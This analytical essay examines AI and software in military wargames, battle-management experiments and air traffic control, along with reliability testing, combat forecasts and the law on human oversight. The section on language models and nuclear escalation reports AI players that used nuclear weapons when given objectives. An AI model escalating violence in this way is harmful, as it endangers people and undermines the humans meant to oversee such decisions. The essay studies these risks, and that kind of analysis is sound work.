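The top level assessed each theatre, decided how far to escalate, revised its objectives and chose a new set of plans. Then it tested them in what RAND called a look-ahead. The system saved the current situation, ran the war forward several days under the existing plan and restored what it had saved. Later it did the same with the new plan, which had to meet its own criteria for success. If the new plan failed, the program looked for another to test, and if no suitable plan was left, it reported this and ended the exercise.

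RAND planned several versions of the program representing each superpower's leadership, nicknamed "Sam" and "Ivan". One Sam might avoid nuclear war at all costs, while another took more risks. Each program was to look ahead using its own assumptions about its opponent, which could be wrong. An Ivan that assumed Sam was timid might predict an easy victory, attack, and then have to revise that assumption when Sam fought back. As of 1985, RAND had included this misjudgement and learning in the system's design but had not yet written the rules for it.

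Analysts liked that they could swap one Ivan for another and rerun the same war, which they couldn't do with human players. But experts on Soviet strategy wrote Ivan's rules, so a run showed what followed from their beliefs about Soviet leaders, not whether those beliefs were right.

People could step in at any point. An analyst could stop the game, inspect or change its data, and rewrite the rules behind a decision. A human team could take over from the top level and pick the plans itself, using the look-ahead to test them. RAND designed a programming language, ABEL, so that military experts could read and modify the rules without being programmers. But Shukiar advised teams against sending orders straight to the combat simulation, because someone might, for example, order a nuclear strike while the rest of the system was still following a conventional plan.

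None of this intervention was compulsory. Within the game, the programs could start a war, escalate it and end it without anyone's approval.

The Air Force now wants something similar with modern AI. In November 2025 it asked companies for systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" in a game and play against each other or against people, according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026). Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, suggested building "personas of commanders and operators". These would be similar to Sam and Ivan, but a persona built from a language model wouldn't have a list of rules that an expert could check line by line.

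### Global 21

The Naval War College kept its human players for Global 21, a war game it ran for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. Compton and his co-authors, who all work at the college, call it the largest and most sophisticated war game in the college's history. Software helped adjudicate part of the action and analyse what had happened.

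The college used a set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard for adjudication, the first time it had done so in a major game. The tools helped determine whether each side could find, locate and track some of the surface ships. Software suits this task because whether a radar detects a ship depends mostly on physics rather than human behavior.

A fleet commander might order a group of ships to patrol an area, but the Virtual Wizard simulation needed each ship's position, course and speed. The designers therefore appointed a few players as Battle Watch officers, who followed the action minute by minute and made these smaller decisions within the limits of the orders. Analysts had to record whether each decision came from a commander or a watch officer. Otherwise they might have blamed a fleet's plan for a course change that a watch officer chose.

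Compton and colleagues also warn that software can shape the game. If a model takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to build the turns around that hour. If it accepts orders only in a certain format, players may give only the orders that fit.

For analysis, the college tried the Multi-Agent Generative Engine (MAGE), an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute. Analysts uploaded data during the game, and MAGE helped identify key findings on the game's research questions. The analysts kept these findings separate from the ones people produced and compared the two sets afterwards. This was a good idea, because analysts who saw the AI's list first might have stopped looking for anything it had missed.

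The article calls MAGE and the other AI tools "super intelligence", or "SI", which Losey explains is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The term doesn't mean that the tools were cleverer than the analysts, and the results suggest that they weren't. Compton and his co-authors conclude that the AI tools were better at describing the game than at judging what had mattered in it, though they don't say how often the two sets of findings agreed.

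The data caused part of the problem. One adjudicator might identify a ship by its hull number, another by a three-letter code and another by its name. The record of a single decision might be split between a slide, a spreadsheet and somebody's notes. The AI often couldn't put these together, though an analyst who knew the scenario could. The tools also performed poorly when a decision only became important several turns later. For example, losing one ship may hardly matter unless it was the only one that could do a particular job.

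Compton and his co-authors recommend giving every unit a single identifier and logging each decision with its time, the player's reason and the result. These changes would also help human analysts and let anyone trace an AI finding back to the evidence. They limit their criticism to the tools on the college's secure network, and they plan to keep using MAGE.

The simulation also cost a lot in computers, secure networks, floor space and people. Engineers can run a model without knowing whether its answer makes military sense, and officers who would know often can't run it, so a game needs both. The paper recommends paying for a simulation only where human adjudicators can't produce a credible result alone.

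### The Army staff college's game

Students and instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers in Kansas, built an AI-enabled war game in a little over a week, at no cost, with tools they already had. According to DVIDS, the American military's media service, 32 students in two groups then used it to test courses of action in a one-day exercise.

In each turn, the students entered details of their plan and got back about a page and a half of text and visuals on how events unfolded. They reviewed this and typed corrections or clarifications before going on. A photo caption in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes them checking the AI's version of the enemy's reaction in November 2025.

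A turn took about 20 minutes, including the corrections, and the students completed nine in the day. The usual version, which uses dice, allows about two. The college also says the AI exposed blind spots in the students' plans.

Nine turns let students see more consequences of a plan, which is useful in a classroom. But nobody reports testing whether the AI's outcomes were realistic, or whether students who used it planned better than students who rolled dice. The enthusiasm comes from the college's press office and the people who built the game. Some of those people were fairly cautious. Captain Regina Ebell, one of the builders, said that students had to learn not to ask one question and accept the first answer.

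### DASH and AI-generated plans

In the games so far, people mostly wrote the plans and software worked out the results. In summer 2025, the Air Force began a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these experiments, software instead proposed courses of action to battle managers, the people who follow a battle as it develops and help match aircraft and weapons to targets.

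The Air Force claimed that in the first experiment AI made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes. The second, DASH 2, is better documented. Henley describes it in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an Air Force release. Six teams from companies and one from the Air Force watched crews choose weapons for targets without help, then built software to assist them. They had two weeks. At the end, the organisers compared the speed, number of options and quality that crews achieved with and without the software.

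The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A commander who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to review 300. The tools also ranked their recommendations, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). With 300 options, the ranking largely determines which one is chosen, because few people will read past the first handful.

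Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people. In one case only 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, says that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Claude blamed the two-week deadline and said that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

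Even the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Claude's figures work out to about 400 times as many plans per minute, but Collins quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind DASH, as saying that the machines were 16 times faster. The two men may have been measuring different things.

DASH 3, in September 2025, gave the software a harder job. It had to propose whole sequences of actions, such as getting a bomber to a target with refuelling aircraft and protection from air defences. American, Canadian and British crews took part. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives these results:

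| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Share that were workable | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The comparison favors the software because it sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. Henley doesn't give the other tools' scores, the number of plans or the names of the judges. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) also notes that Air Force training doesn't usually cover this kind of scenario, which may help explain why fewer than half of the human plans were workable.

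The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Claude's example of a subtle mistake in DASH 2 involved the weather, so the later test may have missed the sort of error he described. The organisers said they watched for hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, and saw none.

Crews treated the plans as drafts. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more. She described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This seems to conflict with the 97 percent figure, although a workable plan can still need improving.

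In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools from the first three experiments in a larger one called MASH. Ohlund explained there that the output has to remain a set of options because air battle managers, who have no authority to launch a cyber or space operation, prepare choices for the general who does (Siegel, *In the Seat*). He wants computers to consider every possible combination and give the right commander the best "menu of decisions". In July he said that the early results again showed much faster decisions, but that his team was still analysing the data (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

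The Air Force held another DASH event later in 2026, this time with a Space Force member leading the crew. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth, who works on integrating the tools, said the programme is designed to let successful software move to the classified networks where crews would use it in real operations.

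## Why the software's answer is not acted on directly

Designers could connect these tools directly to aircraft and military units, but they usually leave it to people to act on the software's advice, partly for technical reasons. The software may lack important facts, and nobody can test it enough to prove it safe. Combat models also have little real evidence behind them, and language models can give opposite advice when someone changes the task. These reasons vary in strength, and some apply to human decision-makers too.

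### Missing information

In a hypothetical case, a conflict tool finds that two airliners at 35,000 feet will pass too close and suggests that one of them climb to 37,000. A minute earlier, that airliner's crew told the controller by radio that it was still too heavy to go higher, but nobody entered this into the computer. The controller ignores the suggestion and turns the other aircraft. If the software had sent the instruction itself, the crew would have had to refuse it, leaving less time to find another solution.

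Some of what a controller hears would be hard to enter into the software. Ross Sagun, a former pilot and controller, says that stress in a pilot's voice is a key sign of trouble and that AI may not be able to detect it (Eadicicco, 2025, *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?*).

In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article on what science fiction could teach computing professionals, Clarke (1993) calls a decision structured if a known procedure can settle it using clearly defined data. In the second part, published in January 1994, he argues that delegating any less structured decision to a machine "invites errors and mishaps". He describes the usual compromise for partly structured decisions, in which software gathers data and tries out alternatives while a person decides.

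By this standard, calculating whether two aircraft will pass within five miles of each other is structured. Choosing how to keep them apart is less structured, because a crew may report a fault, a storm or a sick passenger, and designers can't list every such event in advance. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) gives similar reasons for keeping controllers. It says that the models of decision-making inside automated tools are too simple, that no designer can foresee every situation, and that automation is especially bad at detecting its own failures.

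But Clarke calls the choice of what to automate provisional, because research keeps turning unstructured decisions into structured ones. Much of the information that air traffic software lacks is missing only because nobody has entered it. If crews sent their altitude limits by data link, the software could rule out the climb in the example. This argument therefore supports leaving the decision to controllers today, but it will weaken as more information reaches the computer. It will probably hold longest for events that no one has thought of.

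An enemy's intentions are harder to supply to a simulation because no sensor measures them, but the commander doesn't know them either. A person has an advantage over the simulation only when they know something relevant that the staff left out of it, such as a report that arrived overnight or the opposing general's habit of attacking early.

Clarke admits that people routinely make mistakes too, but he thinks trained people may still make fewer serious ones, because common sense tells them when the usual approach doesn't fit. He adds that a more important reason for having software only advise may be a preference he calls "arational". People would rather suffer from the mistake of an incompetent human, whom they can understand, than from the mistake of a machine they can't. This preference may help explain why the custom is so popular, but it isn't evidence that the custom is safe.

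### What testing can prove

Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that life-critical systems have traditionally had to keep their chance of failure to between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.

The amount of testing this requires is easy to calculate. Suppose a program fails at random, at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). If testers see no failures, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below λ once this chance has dropped to 5 percent:

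e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Testing for a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of running the program without a failure. That would take one computer 342,000 years, or a thousand computers 342 years. If the program failed even once, the testers would need longer.

Butler and Finelli consider a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

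They also examine two shortcuts. One is to record how much rarer failures become as programmers remove bugs, and to project the trend forward. By that projection, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs from one experimental program to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and use the answer most versions give. If each version is wrong once in a million runs, and their errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, attributes this to programmers tending to make similar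 mistakes and to some inputs being difficult for every version.

Updates make the problem worse. A repair can introduce a new fault, so Littlewood says the cautious approach is to treat repaired software as a new program and count only the failure-free hours since the repair. This rule would be severe for AI systems that developers update every few months. A thousand copies running without failure for three months would total about 2.2 million hours, enough to support a claim of no more than one failure in 730,000 hours. A rate of one failure in a billion hours is more than a thousand times lower. Sagun, the former controller, also told Eadicicco that AI changes so fast that it would be hard to certify.

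The arithmetic correctly shows that testers can't prove the software is reliable enough, but the software may still be reliable. Littlewood points out that some systems have turned out to be extremely dependable in use, and that the safety records of recent airliners support the claims engineers made before those aircraft entered service. Aviation already lets some software act without this kind of proof. The flight-control software on such aircraft has a target of one failure in a billion hours, and it moves the control surfaces without a pilot approving each movement.

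The industry relies instead on careful development and checking. Littlewood objects that no evidence shows good practice alone is enough to reach such targets. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is a little more hopeful about measurement and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

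Human controllers don't meet the one-in-a-billion test either. They make mistakes, and nobody could watch a controller for 3 billion hours. Software errors are more likely to repeat, though. A program that fails on a particular input will normally fail on it every time, in every control centre that uses the same version, whereas one controller's tiredness doesn't affect controllers in other centres. This is a good reason to introduce software gradually, but it doesn't justify holding software to a standard that people would fail. A fairer test would compare the error rates of software and controllers on the same traffic.

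Adding a controller does not solve the problem of proof either. Suppose testers have shown that a program gives a dangerous instruction less than once in 100,000 hours, which would take 400 computers about a month. If controllers catch half of these instructions, less than one gets through every 200,000 hours. Controllers would have to catch 9,999 out of every 10,000 to reduce the rate to one in a billion hours.

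A second, much simpler program might do more. Littlewood describes safety systems, such as one at the Sizewell nuclear power station in England, in which a simple system backs up a complicated one. Suppose the complicated system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 percent chance that the simple one contains any fault. If the probabilities are independent, the chance that both systems fail is at most one in a million. In air traffic control, the backup might block any instruction that would bring two aircraft within five miles of each other, but it wouldn't catch an instruction to climb that an aircraft was too heavy to follow.

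### Combat models and the 1991 Gulf War

Developers can compare a conflict probe's predictions with what real aircraft do 20 minutes later, thousands of times a day. Wars are much rarer than flights, so developers of combat models have far fewer real outcomes to learn from.

*The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), a RAND Corporation paper, called the Pentagon's approach to developing and using combat models "fatally flawed". Davis and Blumenthal had both built such models. They said that the Pentagon spent little on collecting evidence about how combat works, and that military organisations often accepted new models for bad reasons. They might accept a model because it gave the same answers as the old one but faster, or because it matched the impressions of the most senior officer involved.

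The combat models calculated losses in great detail but reduced command and tactics to stereotypes in the input data. Officers who used them in war games "learned" that attacks fail without a large advantage in numbers, because the models underestimated the effect of surprise, fast movement and attacks from the side. In early 1989, policymakers asked how far NATO could cut its forces and still have enough to cover the ground. Analysts' answers ranged from 15 divisions to 45, and at first the people presenting them didn't mention the disagreement.

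More realistic models don't necessarily make better predictions. Davis and Blumenthal note that the raw ratio of forces has historically had no relationship to who won a battle. The outcomes make more sense once a model includes terrain, preparation and training, but planners may not know the right values until the battle is over. As with the tanks in Lanchester's model, a small error in these values can change the predicted winner. They recommended using combat models more to explore possibilities and organise what people know, and less as "answer machines".

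The paper was written in March 1990 and last updated in mid-February 1991, shortly before an American-led coalition began its ground attack on the Iraqi army in Kuwait, so its assessment of the models was not based on how that war turned out.

The Gulf War provided a rare test of casualty forecasts. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects the main predictions of American losses. In September 1990, US News & World Report said that the country's top military and security officials expected 20,000 to 30,000 dead and wounded. Press reports traced those figures to Pentagon computer models. Others made forecasts over the next few months.

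| Forecast | Basis | Americans killed |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command medical staff, December 1990 | Not stated | 7,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, December 1990 | Computer model | 1,049 to 4,136 |
| Barry Posen, November 1990 | Loss rates in earlier wars | 1,000 in his lower estimate |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Judgement of the two armies' quality | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Actual result | | Just under 400 |

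The last figure comes from Brookings' *Counting Casualties*, which says direct enemy action caused only about 150 of the deaths. Accidents and friendly fire caused the rest. In the ground war itself, 79 Americans died, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

Almost everyone guessed too high, and the official numbers were the furthest off. Mearsheimer, who used no computer model, came closest. "I called this one," he said in The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991). But he too failed to foresee the long air campaign, and he wrongly expected the coalition to break through the heart of the Iraqi defences. With so many forecasters, someone was likely to come close, and one war can't show that judgement is generally better than modelling.

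Some of the bad forecasts did not come from computers. In *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, an American army study, Anderson finds that planners at the Third Army headquarters badly overestimated casualties by applying the army's own doctrine. Anderson says that Trevor Dupuy's organisation did far better with a quantitative method based on past battles. Dupuy's preferred scenario was still far off, with about 1,150 Americans killed, slightly more than in Epstein's best case.

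Epstein defended his model by telling the Los Angeles Times that "the Iraqis didn't resist". *The Perfect Enemy*, an assessment of the war, similarly argues that Iraq's army lacked effective defences, tactics, morale and leadership. This may excuse the model's arithmetic, but it is a strong reason not to act on the result automatically, because whether the enemy will fight is one of the most important facts about a war, and the model could only include it as an assumption.

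People also introduced errors when they interpreted the results. In September 1990, Epstein declined to convert his model's output into a number of deaths. Government analysts used the number of troops a division can lose before it stops functioning to conclude that the model implied 32,000 to 48,000 American and Saudi casualties (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Epstein's own forecast that December was 3,000 to 16,000 American casualties.

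The bad forecasts may still have done some good. According to the Dupuy Institute, the early official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a single army corps and a force of marines. Fear of heavy losses was one reason the government approved a larger attack around the side of the Iraqi army. A commander can respond to a frightening forecast by improving the plan, whereas a program that compared predicted losses with a fixed limit might have cancelled the attack. However, the better plan doesn't explain why the forecasts were wrong, because in mid-February the army's personnel command still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days.

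Later work suggests the problem didn't go away quickly. *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns* found that simulations failed to reproduce important patterns in real casualty data. In *Combat Modeling Issues*, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver complained that debates about building the next generation of models too often went no further than labels. The Dupuy Institute, which is named after one of the forecasters and isn't neutral, said in 2016 that many of the questions from 1991 were still open. It has also reported that three analysts published a partial rebuttal of its criticism in 2018.

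### Language models and nuclear escalation

Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can play a commander in a war game without anyone writing rules for them. Their choices can depend heavily on how people set up the game.

An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, describes a game in which AI players ran Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The designers expected the crisis to escalate because Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024 and Kenneth Payne in 2026 had reported escalation by language models. Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of his simulations.

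The designers changed the game between rounds:

- In the first round, the players set their own aims. They avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations.
- In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations.
- In the third, the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. This time the game escalated to nuclear use.

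The designers suggest that escalation may come more from the goals in a game than from any built-in tendency of the models. In an earlier War on the Rocks essay, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had explained it differently, arguing that the text used to train language models contains a lot about threats and nuclear strategy and relatively little about calming a crisis.

The experiment can't show which explanation is right, as its designers say. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. His players had specified goals, and they chose from a menu of moves, while theirs could write any move they liked. Both explanations could be right if a goal such as winning a dispute makes the model draw on the more aggressive parts of its training.

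The third round is more relevant to military planning than the first two, because a headquarters that asks software for a plan nearly always gives it an objective, such as retaking a town or keeping a strait open. The calm behaviour of players with no assigned goal is thus not very reassuring. A staff using a language model would need to vary the wording of the objective, much as analysts vary the numbers in a combat simulation, and tell the commander if the recommendation changes.

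Running the same version of a simulation hundreds of times wouldn't correct a bias that every run shares. The War on the Rocks essay recommends comparing different models and instructions, and checking the results against something outside the model.

Human players have biases too. According to the essay, war games generally push players towards action more than real life does, and AI players should be judged against human players instead of perfection. The designers didn't run the same three rounds with people, so nobody knows whether human players given Red's instructions would have been more restrained.

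### When advising costs less than acting

These problems don't mean that a person should always make the final decision. People who check advice sometimes miss errors or reject good advice, and checking takes time. In 2000, Sheridan and Parasuraman compared people and automation by expected value, which means weighting each possible result by how likely it is. The simpler comparison below follows the same idea.

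Advising is cheaper than acting when:

error rate × share of errors people catch × cost of a wrong action

is greater than:

rate of correct advice × share people wrongly reject × cost of missing it, plus the cost of delay

Suppose the software is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, people catch half of its errors, and a wrong action causes 1,000 units of harm. On average, having people check the software's advice prevents 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 0.5 units of harm per decision. Suppose also that people wrongly reject 2 percent of the correct advice, causing 10 units of harm each time, and that the delay causes 0.1 units per decision. Checking then causes 0.999 × 0.02 × 10 + 0.1, or about 0.3 units of harm per decision. This is less than the 0.5 units it prevents, so it is better for the software to advise than to act.

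These numbers are invented, and the next table shows what happens when one of them changes.

| Change | Saved by checking | Cost of checking | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.3 | Advising |
| People catch only a fifth of errors | 0.2 | 0.3 | Acting |
| Software is wrong once in 10,000 decisions | 0.05 | 0.3 | Acting |
| Delay costs 1 unit | 0.5 | 1.2 | Acting |
| A wrong action costs 10,000 units | 5 | 0.3 | Advising |

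With the original costs, people have to catch at least 30 percent of the errors to make checking worthwhile. A designer therefore needs to measure the share they catch, which may fall over time if people check less carefully as the software improves.

The comparison also gives testers a more useful target than one failure in a billion hours. If people catch half the software's errors, letting it act leads to a smaller average loss when it is wrong less than about once in 1,700 decisions. Testers could show this with 95 percent confidence by observing about 5,000 correct decisions in a row, provided the cases were typical of real use. If a wrong action could destroy an airliner, with a loss of a million units, they would need about 5 million correct decisions in a row.

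An air traffic agency could collect 5,000 decisions fairly quickly by running the software alongside controllers without connecting it to any aircraft, and with enough traffic it might eventually collect 5 million. Whenever the controller and the software chose differently, the agency would still have to judge what would have happened if the software's choice had been followed. A military headquarters can run 5,000 simulated battles in an afternoon, but it cannot check them against that many real battles.

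## Who is legally responsible for the order

When a clearance or a military order causes harm, investigators and courts ask who had the authority to give it. Aviation rules give that authority to controllers and pilots, and the law of war places duties on commanders. Software can't hold a licence or stand trial, so it can't take over those duties, however good its advice is.

### Controllers and pilots

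The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that countries base their aviation rules on. Annex 11, its standards for air traffic services, lists preventing collisions as one purpose of the service. It also puts each controlled flight under only one control unit at a time, so investigators can tell which unit was responsible for an aircraft at any moment.

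When software raises a short-term conflict alert, ICAO's procedures (Document 4444) require the controller to assess the situation without delay and, if necessary, act to keep or restore separation. The FAA's handbook for controllers, Order JO 7110.65, has a similar instruction and also requires controllers to put separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts ahead of their other work. Controllers have a duty to separate aircraft whether or not an alert appears.

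ICAO's rules of the air and American regulations both give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. A pilot can depart from a clearance in an emergency, and must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller says otherwise. But a pilot told to climb usually can't tell whether the altitude above is free, and relies on the controller to know.

Suppose a conflict tool suggests a climb to 37,000 feet because it has lost track of a third aircraft already there. The controller reads out the clearance, the pilot climbs, and the aircraft passes too close to the third. The controller had a duty to keep them apart, even though the tool suggested the climb. The pilot followed a clearance that looked normal from the cockpit. The organisation that installed the tool may have known for months that it sometimes lost track of aircraft.

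European law covers that organisation too. Under Regulation 2017/373, companies and agencies that provide air traffic services need a certificate and a safety management system. Before they change their "functional system", they must assess whether the change is safe. The functional system includes people, procedures, equipment and software, so the assessment of a new tool must also cover the controllers who will use it.

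The person responsible for a clearance isn't necessarily the one who pays for the damage. In the United States, people who sue over a federal controller's negligence sue the government. Controllers may still face discipline or, in some countries, criminal charges.

IFATCA, the controllers' federation, wants the law to define controllers' responsibilities explicitly when they work with automation. Its policy is that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they couldn't check, or for a loss of separation caused by an automated resolution advisory. In the example, this would protect a controller whose only source of information was the faulty display. It would help less if the third aircraft also appeared on another screen and the controller had ten seconds to look.

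### European rules on AI

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority expects controllers to keep a central position of operational authority as their tools become more advanced, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Interacting With Automation*. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out what should change when those tools use AI. EASA (2026) describes four levels in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators. The last column below is an interpretation.

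| EASA level | What the AI does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0, information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to a decision | A person |
| 1, assistance | Helps people gather information, analyse it or decide | A person |
| 2, cooperation or collaboration | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight | The AI, with a person overseeing it |
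| 3, advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Mostly the AI |

Advisory-only systems belong at levels 0 and 1 on this scale. A tool that suggests a single climb is only at level 1, although it is at level 4 on the ten-level scale.

EASA is still developing its rules for these levels. In March 2024 it published guidance covering levels 1 and 2, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's September 2026 paper mentions only the first proposal. In June 2026 the agency also published draft guidance exploring level 3, including operations in which the human user might be remote or absent. These documents are guidance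 and proposals, so they don't yet bind controllers or providers.

The September paper accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough." It suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic when something goes wrong, and who remains responsible under advanced automation, but it doesn't answer the second question.

EASA also suggests that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output, but should have to meet a standard that matches the risk if people rely on the output without that check. By this reasoning, a provider couldn't avoid scrutiny by labelling a tool advisory if its controllers never had time to check the advice.

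The EU's AI Act affects aviation mostly through aviation law. Its Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that officials writing rules for AI safety components must consider the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include keeping records and designing systems that people can oversee effectively. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A combat simulation built only for an army therefore falls outside it. If the company also sells the software to a civilian emergency service, the exclusion doesn't cover that use.

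### The commander's duty before an attack

The main treaty rule on precautions in attack is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and to take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

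The duty under Article 57 doesn't depend on which tools the planners use. In a hypothetical case, a staff simulates an attack on an ammunition store, and the simulation predicts few civilian deaths. If the building is now a shelter, the prediction is worthless because the staff entered the wrong kind of building. The commander can't meet the duty by citing the simulation, and the officers who planned the attack have their own duties.

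"Feasible" leaves room for circumstances. A commander whose troops are under fire can't spend a day checking a target, and the law doesn't expect it. But if a headquarters chooses a faster way of working, staff could come to treat a two-minute check as all that is feasible, even though it is their own process that limits them to two minutes. Since Article 57 also covers planners, there is a good case for judging the decision to adopt that process too.

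### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input, generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, though some defensive weapons are exempt.

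The directive applies only to weapon systems. A classroom war game is clearly outside it, and so is a planning tool that produces a slide for the commander. Software that finds targets, ranks them and passes the list to a weapon is harder to classify. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could bring some advisory software under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest tightening of the definitions, since people already use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things.

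The January 2023 edition was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The update was due around 3 September, but the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest public version.

The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that respects the chain of command. It also holds commanders accountable, but that passage concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy and does not mention the use of force. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the revision sped up the introduction of weapons, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement.

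Congress may define that judgement more closely. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require autonomous weapons and military AI to allow human supervision and intervention, and to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) says the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, congressional staff were negotiating a compromise between the Senate and House bills. Both bills expire if Congress doesn't pass a final version before 3 January 2027.

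Military doctrine may be moving the other way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting guidance, revised in April 2026, that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the action goes ahead unless someone stops it, this is a veto system. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Both accounts could be accurate, since the official was describing current systems rather than future ones.

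### Nuclear weapons

American law is more specific about nuclear weapons. In a defence act for the 2025 financial year, Congress set the policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in AGORA's database of AI laws). A positive action means somebody has to do something, so a system that launched unless an officer stopped it would violate the policy.

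The principle covers carrying out a decision but not the advice that leads to it. A president could read an AI-generated assessment of an incoming attack, believe it and order a launch, and officers could then carry out the order by hand. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the President's decision as well as executing it.

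Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security came with a framework that made this promise a rule for government agencies. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded the earlier one and its associated guidance. The new memorandum's public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether a similar rule remains in force.

The Senate committee's draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft wouldn't ban AI from nuclear targeting, as a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

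### Does a responsible person have real control?

The need for someone to answer for the result is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but it doesn't show that the person must approve each action. People often use this argument to defend advisory-only design. If software cleared an aircraft into another's path, they argue, the victims' families would have no controller to question, and no controller would have had a personal reason to check the clearance. But a provider could name a manager who answers for everything an automatic system does, much as an officer can answer for switching on an autonomous weapon.

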